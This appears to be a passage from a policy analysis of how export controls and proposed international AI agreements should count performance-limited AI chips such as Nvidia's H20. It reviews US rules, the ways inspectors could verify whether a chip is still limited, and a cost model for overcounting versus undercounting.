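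Larger models are harder to run on this cluster. Nvidia's workstation cards of this generation have no NVLink and communicate through the server's ordinary expansion slots. DeepSeek-V3 takes up 671 gigabytes at 8 bits per weight. Eight cards have 672 gigabytes of memory, which leaves almost no room for users' requests, so an operator would need to spread the model over more cards, probably in two servers. The data for each token would then cross slow links several times. Training a model of that size on this cluster would be harder still, though DeepSeek's experience suggests that good engineers could recover part of the lost performance.

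### Thresholds for single chips and caps on totals

Pooling defeats a rule that applies to each chip separately. Suppose an agreement restricts only chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. A country could then own any number of H20s, because each has a TPP of 2,368. With 10,000 of them, it would have about as much computing power as 1,500 H100s.

A cap on total capability catches this pool without assuming what the chips could do if unlocked. It counts each H20 as 0.15 H100-equivalents, for a total of 1,500. The type rule gives 10,000, but linking the chips can't supply the other 8,500. The table applies the three rules to the clusters above and to this imaginary one. For the PRO 5500, the type rule uses the best product on the same die, the RTX PRO 6000, which counts as about half an H100.

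| Pool | Chips at or above 4,800 TPP | Total as sold (H100-equivalents) | Total under the type rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 H800s | 2,048 | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| 384 Ascend 910Cs | 384 | 303 | about 303 |
| 5,000 RTX PRO 5500s | 0 | about 1,500 | about 2,500 |
| 10,000 H20s | 0 | 1,500 | 10,000 |

The as-sold total overestimates a pool's arithmetic because it ignores losses from communication and failures. It can still understate the pool's value for inference. 10,000 H20s have as much memory bandwidth as 11,900 H100s, but the same gap exists for a single H20. A cap that also counted bandwidth would fix this, whereas the type rule would get close to the right number only by accident.

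So pooling is a good reason to replace per-chip thresholds with totals, but by itself it doesn't justify counting a chip as more capable than it is.

A customs officer can apply a per-chip threshold by looking up a product's score, though, while a cap on totals requires an inventory of every chip a country or company owns. Workstation and gaming cards are hard to inventory because many are in offices and homes. An agreement would probably exempt the weakest chips, which would bring back a per-chip threshold at a lower level. With a cut-off at 1,000 TPP, matching 10,000 H100s would take more than 158,000 exempt chips. The drawbacks of pooling would make that a poor way to evade the cap, and a lower cut-off would increase them.

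Regulators can also combine the two approaches. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply chips for a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China and certain other countries. That is the TPP of about 758 H100s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit applies to the total across linked data centres, so an operator can't avoid it by dividing the chips between buildings. But the rule covers only chips that export law already classifies as advanced. Five thousand cards just under 4,800 TPP each would total almost 24 million TPP, nearly twice the limit, but the rule would not apply if each card fell outside that classification.

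### When only the links are slower

DeepSeek's success might still seem to support counting limited chips at their maximum capability. Nvidia cut the bandwidth of the H800's links by more than half, yet DeepSeek trained a leading model on these chips. If limiting the links reduces a chip's usefulness so little, perhaps an agreement should ignore the limit and count every H800 as an H100.

The published figures suggest that the H800's slower links reduced DeepSeek's training efficiency only slightly. At six operations per active weight per token, each H800 averaged about 340 trillion useful operations per second, or 35% of its 16-bit peak, over the 14.8 trillion tokens of the main training run. Meta reported 38% to 43% for its largest Llama 3 model on H100s with full-speed links.

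The comparison is rough. DeepSeek did most of its multiplication at 8 bits, where the peak is twice as high, so it may have lost more than these percentages show. But mixture-of-experts models need more communication than Meta's model did, and would probably have run less efficiently on H100s too. DeepSeek's engineers also had to fit the model's design to the network, which the percentages don't reflect.

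The argument is still mostly right about the H800, but it doesn't require a type rule. That rule would change an H800's count only if the agreement gave weight to links. If arithmetic, memory bandwidth and links each made up a third of the score, an H800 would count as 0.81 H100s as sold and 1.00 under the type rule. DeepSeek's results would then be a reason to give links less weight for every chip, including chips that nobody has limited.

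The argument also doesn't extend to the H20, where Nvidia cut the arithmetic instead of the links. DeepSeek's engineers could overlap slow communication with computation because their chips had computation to spare. Engineers have no similar way to schedule around missing arithmetic, so an H20 could match an H100 in training only if someone unlocked it.

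## How export controls and draft AI agreements count limited chips

No treaty limits AI chips yet, but the United States has restricted sales to China since October 2022, so it has had to decide how much limited chips count. Its export rules nearly always rate a chip by what the finished product can do. Nvidia designed the A800, the H800 and the H20 to fall below the limits, and the US government twice responded by changing which capabilities it measured, without starting to count disabled circuits. The rules for chip factories and for encryption products, which are more specialised, come closer to a type rule.

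### From the A800 to the H20

The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it met both of two thresholds. Its arithmetic score, which worked much like today's TPP, had to be at least 4,800, and its links to other chips had to carry at least 600 gigabytes per second. The A100 scored 4,992 and its links carried exactly 600. Nvidia could therefore make a chip exportable by slowing only its links, as it did with the A800 and H800.

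The rule did cover chips with slow links if software could make them faster, because its link threshold applied to chips that had the threshold speed or were "programmable to have" it. This probably explains why Nvidia stressed that the A800 could not be programmed to exceed the limit. The wording left unclear whether a chip counts as programmable if only its maker has the signing key needed to lift the limit.

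The US government changed the test in October 2023 after learning that chips outside the 2022 limits offered "nearly comparable" training capability, as the Bureau of Industry and Security later explained. According to the National Law Review, the new rule dropped link speed as a criterion and restricted any chip that exceeded either of two thresholds. One was for arithmetic alone, and the other was for performance density, which is a chip's total processing performance (TPP) divided by its die area in square millimetres. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that the changes were meant to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones that have the same total computing power.

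The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) sets two tiers of thresholds. A chip belongs to a tier if it meets either condition in that tier's row.

| Tier | One condition | The other condition |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | TPP of 4,800 or more | TPP of 1,600 or more and density of 5.92 or more |
| Lower | TPP from 2,400 to 4,800 and density from 1.6 to 5.92 | TPP of 1,600 or more and density from 3.2 to 5.92 |

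Exporters needed a licence to sell upper-tier data-centre chips to China, and the government would normally refuse it. They could sell some lower-tier chips there after notifying the government. The A800 and H800 both fell into the upper tier because they had kept the arithmetic rates of the chips they were based on.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | 2022 test | 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
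| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Restricted | Restricted |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Free | Restricted |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | Restricted | Restricted |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | Free | Restricted |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Free | Free |

The H20's TPP is 32 points below the 2,400 at which the lower tier begins. It also had to pass the density test, and its disabled circuits helped it do so. Its die is 814 square millimetres, so its density is 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.91, which is below 3.2. With the same TPP on a smaller die, the chip would have entered the lower tier at 740 square millimetres and the upper tier at 400. Disabled circuits add to the area but not to the TPP, so they make a chip look weaker under this test, whereas a type rule would make it look stronger.

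### Whether TPP measures the product or the die

The regulation's note on TPP requires a chip's rate of multiply-accumulate operations to be calculated at its "maximum value theoretically possible". Read alone, this phrase could suggest that TPP already includes dormant capability, so that an H20 might be counted as if every SM were switched on.

The rest of the note supports the opposite reading, because it takes the maximum from the manufacturer's published claims, and Nvidia's claims for the H20 describe the chip it sells. The word "theoretically" only distinguishes the peak rate from real performance. Nearly the same phrase appears in an older US formula for rating whole computers, where it refers to the speed of each processor before the speeds are added together.

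The H20's history supports the reading that US law counts a chip's TPP as sold. At the H100's rate, the H20's TPP would have been 15,832, and Nvidia would have needed a licence to sell it to China from the start. Nvidia sold it there without one until April 2025. When the government intervened, it relied on the H20's memory and links and did not recalculate its TPP.

### The memory limit of 2025 and the RTX PRO 5500

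Nvidia told investors in a filing that on 9 April 2025 the US government had required it to obtain licences for the H20 and any other chip with the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed. The requirement closed the loophole that had made the H20 attractive for running models, again by measuring something the chip could already do. The US government promised licences in July and began granting them in August in return for 15% of the revenue, but the Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

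The April decision also helps explain why Nvidia can sell the RTX PRO 5500 to China. Reuters reported in August 2025 that the restrictions started at a memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes per second, and Nvidia had designed an earlier card for China, the RTX 6000D, with 1,398. The PRO 5500 has the same bandwidth, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

The other part of the explanation is that the PRO 5500 is a workstation card. Products not designed or marketed for data centres are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures for Front-End Fabricators* (2025). Without that exemption, the card would probably fail the density test. Its GB202 die measures about 750 square millimetres, so a TPP just under 4,800 would give it a density of about 6.4, in the upper tier.

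The exemption depends on how the maker designs and markets a card, so it still applies when a company like ByteDance orders the card in bulk for its data centres. This account is inferred from the numbers rather than from an official classification of the PRO 5500. If it is right, Nvidia did cap the card's arithmetic, and the PRO 5500 is a limited chip in the same sense as the H20, although the gap between what it does and what its active circuits could do is much smaller than the H20's.

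### The January 2026 rule for the H200

By late 2025, Washington was debating whether to let China have the H200 itself. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced its presumption of denial for such licences with case-by-case review. The new policy covers direct exports from the United States to China and Macau of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is within both limits, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second.

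The policy caps exports of each product at 50% of US shipments of the "same" product since its launch. In *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, put the resulting limit at about 900,000 H200-equivalents. That is 1.7 times Huawei's Ascend output for 2025. The think tank expected the limit to rise by about 150,000 a quarter at first, then level off as US customers moved to newer chips.

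The cap is half of a chip's US sales, so it is zero for a variant made only for China. An H200 with half its arithmetic disabled, if Nvidia sold it only in China, would therefore have less chance of a licence than the full H200. Its TPP would be 7,916, well within the performance limits, but the exporter could not meet the cap and the application would go back to the presumption of denial.

This follows from the text of the rule, although the bureau doesn't discuss the case. The rule's summary supports this reading, since it limits the policy to chips that were commercially available in the United States when the rule came out. The problem might not apply to the H20, because it needs a licence under the April 2025 decision rather than the general thresholds.

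The result depends on what counts as the same product. The rule identifies a product by its TPP, memory bandwidth, link speed, memory capacity and peak power, so a variant with a different TPP is a different product. If the rule identified products by their die instead, US sales of the H200 would allow exports of the variant too. A limit of 900,000 H200s would allow 1.8 million half-speed chips under an as-sold count, or 900,000 under a type rule.

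A day after the rule, President Trump announced a tariff that defines its targets even more narrowly. According to Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026), the tariff applies to chips in either of two ranges. The first range, a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and a memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second, fits the H200, and the second fits AMD's MI325X. The H100 has the same die and TPP as the H200 but falls outside the first range because its memory is slower.

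#### Laboratory tests before export

The January rule is also the first US chip rule to require laboratory testing. Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent American laboratory must choose and test a sample of the chips to confirm that their TPP, memory bandwidth, link speed and memory capacity are no higher than the exporter stated. The exporter must explain any change in a model's specifications since its launch, which makes it harder to sell a different chip under an old name.

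These tests would catch an exporter that sold full H200s as half-speed ones. They are less useful against unlocking, because the laboratory measures what a chip does on arrival and the rule doesn't require it to try to remove limits. A chip capped by firmware could pass with the same results as one that physically lacks the extra circuits. IAPS argues that once the chips are abroad, the bureau has almost no way to enforce the conditions on their use.

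### After the November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It limits the computing power that data centres may provide to Chinese companies, and it requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports. The rule formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing system that the government never enforced.

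The rule's summary mentions no change to the H200 policy, and none of these measures gives a limited chip a higher value. The new country controls don't apply below the thresholds.

Exports under the H200 policy have nevertheless stopped for now. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said on 17 November that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of these products in the quarter that ended on 25 October. IAPS's revenue estimate for the 25% tariff implies a price of about $30,000 per chip, so the quarter's sales would be roughly 80,000 H200s, or 9% of the limit IAPS calculated in January.

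As of early December, Nvidia may export the H200, a strong chip, with a licence but is not doing so. Meanwhile, Chinese companies have ordered millions of PRO 5500s, which appear to need no licence because each card scores below the thresholds.

### Foundries must presume that an advanced chip is restricted

TPP works as long as someone trustworthy knows a chip's performance. A foundry, a factory that makes chips that other companies design and sell, often doesn't. The Bureau of Industry and Security listed several reasons in its January 2025 rule on foundries. Contracts may forbid the foundry to analyse a customer's design, and performance is hard to judge from a design file. A customer acting for a Chinese company may lie about the chip's performance. Another firm may do the packaging and combine several modest dies into one powerful product.

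The bureau's solution was to start from what a foundry can observe. If a foundry or packaging company exports a logic chip made with a "16/14 nanometer" process or a more advanced one, the law presumes that the chip is in the upper tier and intended for data centres. The 2025 rule allowed three ways to overcome the presumption:

- The designer is a company that the US government has approved, or one that qualifies automatically because it is based in Taiwan or certain allied countries and agrees to reporting.
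- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other embargoed countries, and attests that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company on an approved list gives the same attestation.

For products without high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory in the H100, the limit of 30 billion transistors rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. Under an earlier guideline, foundries were supposed to be suspicious at 50 billion, but the bureau found that chips with fewer transistors could also reach the TPP thresholds.

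The transistor figure is an estimate, equal to the area of the die multiplied by the number of transistors that the manufacturing process can fit into a square millimetre. It includes circuits that the maker later switches off, so an H20 and an H100 get the same number. Nvidia gives 80 billion transistors for the GH100 design, or about 98 million per square millimetre. At that density, a die must be smaller than about 305 square millimetres to stay under 30 billion transistors, and the GH100 die is more than two and a half times that size.

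This presumption is the closest thing to SALT II in US chip law. A foundry can measure a die but may not know how fast the finished chip is, much as a satellite could photograph a silo but not count the warheads inside. Unlike SALT II, the presumption only places a chip in a category, without attributing any amount of computing power to it. It can also be overcome. ArentFox Schiff explains that an approved designer can do so with a datasheet showing that the chip's TPP and density are below the thresholds. Nvidia is on the approved list, so the H20 could still be classified by its as-sold figures.

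#### What changed in November 2026

Chinese companies could get around the presumption by setting up a subsidiary in Southeast Asia and splitting a design into chips below the transistor limit. The Korean journalist 이 (2026) reports in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that the November rule is meant to stop this. If the designer or its ultimate parent company is in China, Russia or other countries of concern, or in one of the five newly listed countries, only the designer's status still counts, and attestations from foundries and packaging companies no longer help.

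A Singaporean designer can apply for approval, but a company headquartered in China isn't eligible. The presumption therefore now seems impossible for Chinese designers to overcome, and they need a licence whatever the chip can do. On this reading, a small phone processor made with a 7-nanometre process counts as a data-centre AI chip, which is a much larger overcount than treating an H20 as an H100. The US government can accept this overcount because the burden falls on foreign designers and foundries that didn't negotiate the rule, whereas a treaty would need the consent of the countries whose chips it overcounted.

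The automatic route for designers in allied countries was due to narrow in April 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) postponed this to the end of the year. After that, these designers will qualify by this route only for the 180 days after they apply for approval.

### How encryption controls treat dormant functions

The question of dormant capability arose with encryption products long before it arose with AI chips. For example, a manufacturer may build strong encryption into every unit of a router but enable it only for customers who pay for it. US export controls have a specific test for such products. The test follows a list agreed by the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that coordinate controls on arms and sensitive technology.

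A product counts as having strong encryption if the function is usable, has already been activated, or can be activated without a secure mechanism from the manufacturer. That mechanism must work for only one unit or one customer. A digitally signed certificate or a licence key tied to a serial number would qualify, but a password that worked on every unit would not.

The controls also cover the means of activating a dormant feature. If a company exports a router with dormant encryption and then emails the key, the key itself may need a licence. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security also clarified its controls on software keys for other products.

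US law doesn't apply the encryption test to a chip's arithmetic rate. If it did, chips with similar specifications could get different values, depending on how the maker had limited them.

| Limited product | What can lift the limit | Would the dormant capability count? |
|---|---|---|
| Intel processor with paid upgrades | A key from Intel | No, if each key works for only one processor or customer |
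| RTX 3060 with mining limiter | A leaked driver that worked on most cards | Yes |
| RTX 4090 before October 2026 | No published method | No, as far as anyone knew |
| RTX 4090 since October 2026 | Software from independent developers | Yes |
| H20 | No published method | No, as far as anyone knows |

The main difficulty, as the two rows for the RTX 4090 show, is that public knowledge about a card can change while the card stays the same, as happened in October 2026. An exporter classifies a product before shipping it, so a weakness discovered years later doesn't affect units already abroad. A cap on a country's total stock would have to account for such discoveries, perhaps by raising the counted value of every affected card at once.

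The test also treats encryption as something a product either has or lacks. This yes-or-no approach suits encryption better than arithmetic performance, which an owner might restore only in part. Removing only the H20's Tensor Core limit, for example, might give 0.59 H100-equivalents instead of 0.15 or 1.00. The phrase "any means" raises a similar problem because, taken literally, it includes the physical method for the CMP 170HX, the mining card with the A100's die, which takes 48 hours of work and may destroy the card.

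### Draft AI agreements and verification studies

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) is the most detailed draft treaty on AI chips. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California research group that favours halting the development of superhuman AI. The treaty would place every group of connected AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents under international monitoring. It defines one H100-equivalent as a TPP of 15,840 and adds up the TPP of the individual chips, so the threshold for a group is a total TPP of 253,440.

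The draft agreement defines AI chips broadly and leaves the precise definition to an annex. The term can include hardware designed for other purposes that works well for AI. The draft has no separate rule for chips that perform below their design, and because it borrows the US measure, it appears to count them at the performance they have when sold. If so, an owner could connect 107 H20s without monitoring. Under a type rule, which counts every chip at its model's maximum capability, the limit would be 16.

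Verification studies concentrate on finding chips and checking what they do. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) describes ten methods, including satellite images, customs data, energy monitoring and inspections of data centres and chip factories. Several could help to count H20s, but customs data would at best identify the product, not whether someone had unlocked it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) proposes six layers of checks, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. The monitoring devices might reveal that a chip was faster than its official rating, but only where inspectors had installed them.

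A chip's real speed matters even in schemes that aren't meant to count computing power. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a copy of the weights they are working on, so inspectors could examine a random sample of chips for signs of forbidden training. The sample has to be large enough to include at least one chip from the forbidden run.

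Suppose a country has a million H20s and secretly uses some of them for a run that needs 1,500 H100-equivalents. At the H20's official speed, the run takes 10,000 chips, or 1% of the stock. Inspectors who checked about 300 random chips would have a 95% chance of picking at least one used in the run. If the country had unlocked its H20s to the H100's speed, the run would take only 1,500 chips. Checking 300 would then give the inspectors a 36% chance, and they would need to check about 2,000 to get back to 95%.

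None of these studies appears to propose a rule for counting limited variants, either as sold or at the maximum capability of their type. This is understandable, because most were meant to show that verification is possible at all, and until October 2026 there was little public evidence that owners could unlock AI arithmetic on Nvidia's chips. But an annex listing chips and their values would need a value for limited variants such as the H20.

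## The argument for counting every unit at the maximum, premise by premise

US export law counts a limited chip as sold, and the draft AI agreements appear to do the same, so anyone who wants a type rule has to argue for it. The reasoning behind SALT II suggests an argument with four premises:

1. Owners can remove the limit quickly and cheaply enough to matter.
2. Inspectors cannot confirm whether a particular chip is still limited.
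3. Counting a chip too low does more harm than counting it too high.
4. Counting chips too high does not drive countries away from the agreement or distort what makers build.

If all four premises hold, an agreement should count every limited chip at its attributed maximum. The conclusion depends on each premise. If owners could never remove the limits, an as-sold count would stay accurate. If inspectors could tell which chips were still limited, the parties could count each chip at its real speed. If overcounting did as much harm as undercounting, or made countries refuse to sign, it might be better to accept the risk of an undercount.

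### What an owner gains by unlocking

The speed and cost of unlocking chips matter only in comparison with other ways of getting computing power. Fully unlocking a million H20s would add 850,000 H100-equivalents, 1.6 times Huawei's Ascend output for 2025. With a working method and several thousand workbenches, a government could do this within a year. That would shorten its breakout time, the time a country needs to reach a forbidden capability once it decides to break an agreement. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher and colleagues let existing chips stay in use but acknowledge that this might make breakout times too short. They think breakout might take a decade or more if the world decommissioned its AI chips and the supply chain behind them.

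Unlocking could increase an owner's total computing power even if it destroyed most of the chips. Suppose a method ruined four of every five H20s. The five chips were worth 0.75 H100-equivalents before, and the survivor would be worth 1.00. The owner would lose four fifths of its memory bandwidth, so this would make sense only for training, but training is what most proposed agreements try to restrict.

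The premise is false if the missing circuits are faulty, because a type rule would then count broken SMs against the owner even though nobody can use them.

A product's name doesn't show how many of its disabled circuits are faulty, but its sales volume gives a hint. Badly flawed dies are rare, so a maker that sells a million heavily cut-down chips must be disabling mostly working circuits. A product that sells in small numbers could consist largely of badly flawed dies.

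Another objection is that restored circuits add less than the peak figures suggest, as Le Comptoir du Hardware's *Des moddeurs lèvent une limitation des Tensor Cores sur les GeForce RTX* (2026) argues about the October unlock of Nvidia's gaming cards. But unrestricted chips also fall short of their peak rates, so an unlocked H20 should be compared with an H100 doing the same job. The H20's greater memory bandwidth would help it, but its lower power limit would slow it in long training runs. A value of 1.00 is therefore probably somewhat too high even for a fully unlocked H20.

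The most serious doubt is that nobody has publicly unlocked an H20. The closest case, the CMP 170HX mining card, has an older die. Unlocking is therefore not certain, but the argument only requires it to be likely enough, and the probability required depends on how serious the consequences of an undercount would be.

So the premise is true of sound circuits behind a firmware cap and plausible for sound circuits behind fuses.

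### What inspectors could find out about one chip

SALT II relied on satellites and other remote sensors, which could not see inside a silo. An AI agreement could let inspectors enter a data centre and test a chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the feasibility of 20 ways to monitor or control AI hardware and classes physical inspection as deployable now. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) likewise argues that inspectors could start immediately by counting chips and installing cameras, and that physical access can often substitute for technical checks that don't exist yet.

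Counting chips shows how many H20s there are. Finding out whether they are still limited takes a test of the chip itself.

#### Speed tests

The simplest test is to time the chip on a large matrix multiplication. A subtler one counts the active SMs. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) describes a program that runs on each SM in turn and times how long it takes to read from different parts of the chip's memory. The delays form a map of the chip. On rented hardware, the program found 132 active SMs on an H200, 148 on a B200 and 170 on an RTX 5090, with no help from Nvidia. During six hours of heavy load on the 5090, all 170 appeared in each of 358 snapshots. If the benchmark report about the H20 is right, the same program should find 78 on an unaltered H20.

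Alpay and Alpay designed the test for people who rent chips and worry that the provider has given them something weaker than they paid for. A provider can't easily make a weak chip look strong. An inspector has to worry about the opposite, because a country that cheats would want its strong chips to look weak. The country could easily do this by lowering the clock speed, reinstalling the original firmware or having the driver hide some SMs, then undo the change when the inspector leaves. A speed test proves only that a chip can do at least a certain amount of work, so it can't rule out that the chip can do more. Alpay and Alpay also say that their method is "not tamper-proof", because whoever controls the machine can refuse to run the program.

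#### Attestation

A chip can also report on its own state, which is called attestation. Nvidia introduced it for AI chips with the Hopper generation, mainly so that cloud customers could check that they were sending confidential data to a genuine, unaltered chip. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed how it works on the H100:

1. At the factory, Nvidia burns a unique secret key into the chip's fuses.
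2. The chip derives a second key from its secrets and its firmware, and uses the first key to certify the second.
3. When a verifier asks, the chip signs a report with the second key. The report has 64 records, each with a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of something such as a piece of firmware or a configuration.
4. The verifier checks the signatures back to Nvidia's root certificate and compares the records with reference values from Nvidia. If one doesn't match, the chip is not in an approved state.

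There is good evidence that these reports reflect the state of a chip's fuses. Nvidia has warned customers about attestation failures on certain Hopper chips whose faulty memory channels it had permanently disabled with fuses. The repaired chips worked normally, but their measurements had changed, and older drivers did not recognise the new values. If blowing a fuse changes the report, reversing a fused limit might change it too.

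Attestation would miss some limits, though. In the Nvidia forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer reports that verification still passed after they loaded a modified version of Nvidia's kernel driver, the part that runs inside the operating system. An unnamed respondent explained that the chip signs measurements of its start-up firmware, its fuses and the firmware the driver loads, but that nothing in the process checks the driver itself. If the maker enforced a cap only in the driver, the owner could therefore remove it without changing the attestation report.

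| Where the maker put the limit | Would attestation reveal its removal? |
|---|---|
| Fuses | Probably, unless the exploit takes effect after the chip has measured them |
| Firmware on the chip | Probably, if the owner has to replace or alter the firmware |
| Driver on the host computer | No |

Even a clean report has to be taken partly on trust. A hash doesn't show how many SMs are active, only that the configuration matches one Nvidia has approved. China might not accept an American company's word about chips in the United States, and the US government would have the same problem with Huawei. Gu and colleagues add that Nvidia's security guarantees exclude sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the package to probe its wiring. A government could attempt that, and if it extracted a chip's secret key, it could sign any report it liked. Scher and Thiergart regard key extraction as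 the main weakness of schemes in which chips report their own location.

Attestation also describes only a chip's current state, and a limit in place now might not hold later. Scher and colleagues point out that chip owners could decline to install updates, so an owner who has found a flaw in the firmware can keep the flawed version.

#### Microscopes, seals and meters

Inspectors could learn more about a type of chip by destroying a few units. *Defense-in-Depth* (2019), a paper on protecting chip designs from theft, describes how an attacker with laboratory equipment can strip down a die and use an electron microscope to tell blown fuses from intact ones. Inspectors could do the same with randomly chosen H20s, which might settle whether Nvidia limited the Tensor Cores with fuses. But they would need to know what each fuse does, and a microscope would not reveal a cap in firmware.

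An agreement could link such findings to particular chips by using the small manufacturing differences that distinguish each chip. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) proposes recording these differences before each chip is sold and testing for them again later. It does this to prove where a chip is, but the parties could attach a certificate of the chip's limits to the same record. Re-enabling dozens of SMs would presumably alter the fingerprint, though nobody seems to have tested this.

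Ansari argues that hardware for verifying agreements should be tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof, meaning that a government may be able to break in but inspectors should be able to see that it did. This standard suits fused limits reasonably well. The method for the CMP 170HX requires physical work on each card, which seals and cameras in a data centre could expose, though they would not reveal new firmware installed over the network.

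A meter inside the chip or attached to it would be better than any of these checks, because inspectors could measure the work chips actually do. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) outlines a design with a separate processor in a secure enclosure that could count operations across many chips. By one estimate that Ansari cites, metering inside the chip would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about retrofitting a device to existing chips, and think one version could be ready for use in less than two years.

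For now, legislators and researchers concentrate on where chips are. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require a way to verify the location of advanced chips through inspections, company statements or signals from the chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the chip industry's trade association called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible", while Nvidia privately told one of the bill's sponsors that it could meet them. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the draft leaves throttling a chip's performance or collecting data on its operation to a later feasibility study. Similarly, *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying AI agreements and finds limits on a chip's arithmetic rate or number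 formats in only two.

Inspectors therefore can't currently confirm that a chip will stay limited between visits if software alone can unlock it. They have a much better chance if the limit is fused and the chip is in a data centre they can enter, and almost none with gaming and workstation cards in offices and homes. (Alpay and Alpay note that Nvidia's attestation isn't available on consumer cards.) The premise is strongest for the chips that are easiest to unlock, so the case for a type rule is much stronger for firmware-capped cards than for the H20.

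### The break-even probability

Whether to count a chip too high or too low is a choice between two possible errors, and a simple model shows how likely unlocking must be before the type rule is the better choice. It is an illustration, not an estimate. Let q be the chance that a limit falls while the agreement is in force, and suppose that an undercount costs k times as much as an overcount of the same size. If the limit holds, the type rule produces an overcount, with an expected cost of 1 − q. If the limit falls, the as-sold count produces an undercount, with an expected cost of k × q. The type rule does better when

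k × q > 1 − q, which is the same as q > 1 / (1 + k)

| Cost of an undercount relative to an equal overcount (k) | The type rule does better if q is above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 19 | 5% |
| 99 | 1% |

With k = 9, an opponent of the type rule must believe that q, the chance of the limit being broken, is below 10%. After 2026, that would be a risky assumption about a firmware cap over a decade. It is much more debatable for the H20, because its limits are partly or wholly in fuses and no one outside Nvidia knows how the Tensor Cores were slowed. For circuits that are truly dead, q is zero, so counting them isn't justified at any value of k.

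The threshold also rises if unlocking would recover only part of the missing capability. An H20 with just its Tensor Core limit removed might reach 0.59 H100-equivalents. The as-sold count would then be 0.44 too low, and the type rule's count would be 0.41 too high. With k = 9, the type rule does better only if the chance of this partial unlock is above 19%.

#### Why k might be large or small

An undercount is dangerous mainly because it can stay secret. A country that quietly unlocks its chips could start a forbidden training run before anyone reacts, whereas an overcounted country can see the error and complain. Scher and colleagues argue for conservative limits on AI development because nobody can predict when systems will become dangerous, and the same reasoning favours a high k. They also cite evidence that the operations needed to reach a given AI capability fall by a factor of three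 each year. On that trend, a hidden stock nine times too small for a dangerous run today would be big enough in two years.

But k depends on the agreement's purpose. If the purpose is to prevent a single catastrophic training run, a k of 9 may be too low. If the agreement only divides up a market or keeps two countries' AI industries roughly equal, the two errors do similar harm and k is close to 1, so the type rule would need about a 50% chance of unlocking.

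Overcounting also creates a security risk. A country credited with more computing power than it has may feel exposed and leave the agreement. If the agreement then collapses, everyone loses its protection, and the overcount will have done more harm than the undercount it was meant to prevent.

Other parts of an agreement can make an undercount less harmful. The draft treaty requires monitoring for any cluster with more total memory than 16 H100s, or 1,280 gigabytes, even if its arithmetic falls below the threshold. An H20 has 96 gigabytes, so a cluster of 14 would need monitoring whether or not the chips could be unlocked. Under the arithmetic threshold alone, an owner could connect more than a hundred without monitoring.

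Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI figures in which 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips can be traced to a particular company. Another 1.12 million are attributed only to China as a whole, and 3.36 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. A hidden stock makes an undercount worse, because a government could combine secret chips with unlocked ones. The dispute over the H20 therefore matters, even though it may look minor compared with millions of chips that nobody can place. Scher and colleagues already expect China and the United States to suspect each other of hiding chips, and doubts about unlocking would add to that suspicion.

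#### One discovery can free a whole model

If q is 10% for a million H20s, the expected undercount is 85,000 H100-equivalents, but the real undercount will be close to either zero or 850,000. Every H20 has the same design, so if someone finds a way to unlock one, the rest are probably vulnerable too.

If each H20 independently had a 10% chance of being unlocked, unlocking would almost certainly add between 84,000 and 86,000 H100-equivalents, and the parties could simply add 85,000 to the count. With a shared flaw, that adjusted count of 235,000 would be 85,000 too high if the limit held and 765,000 too low if it failed.

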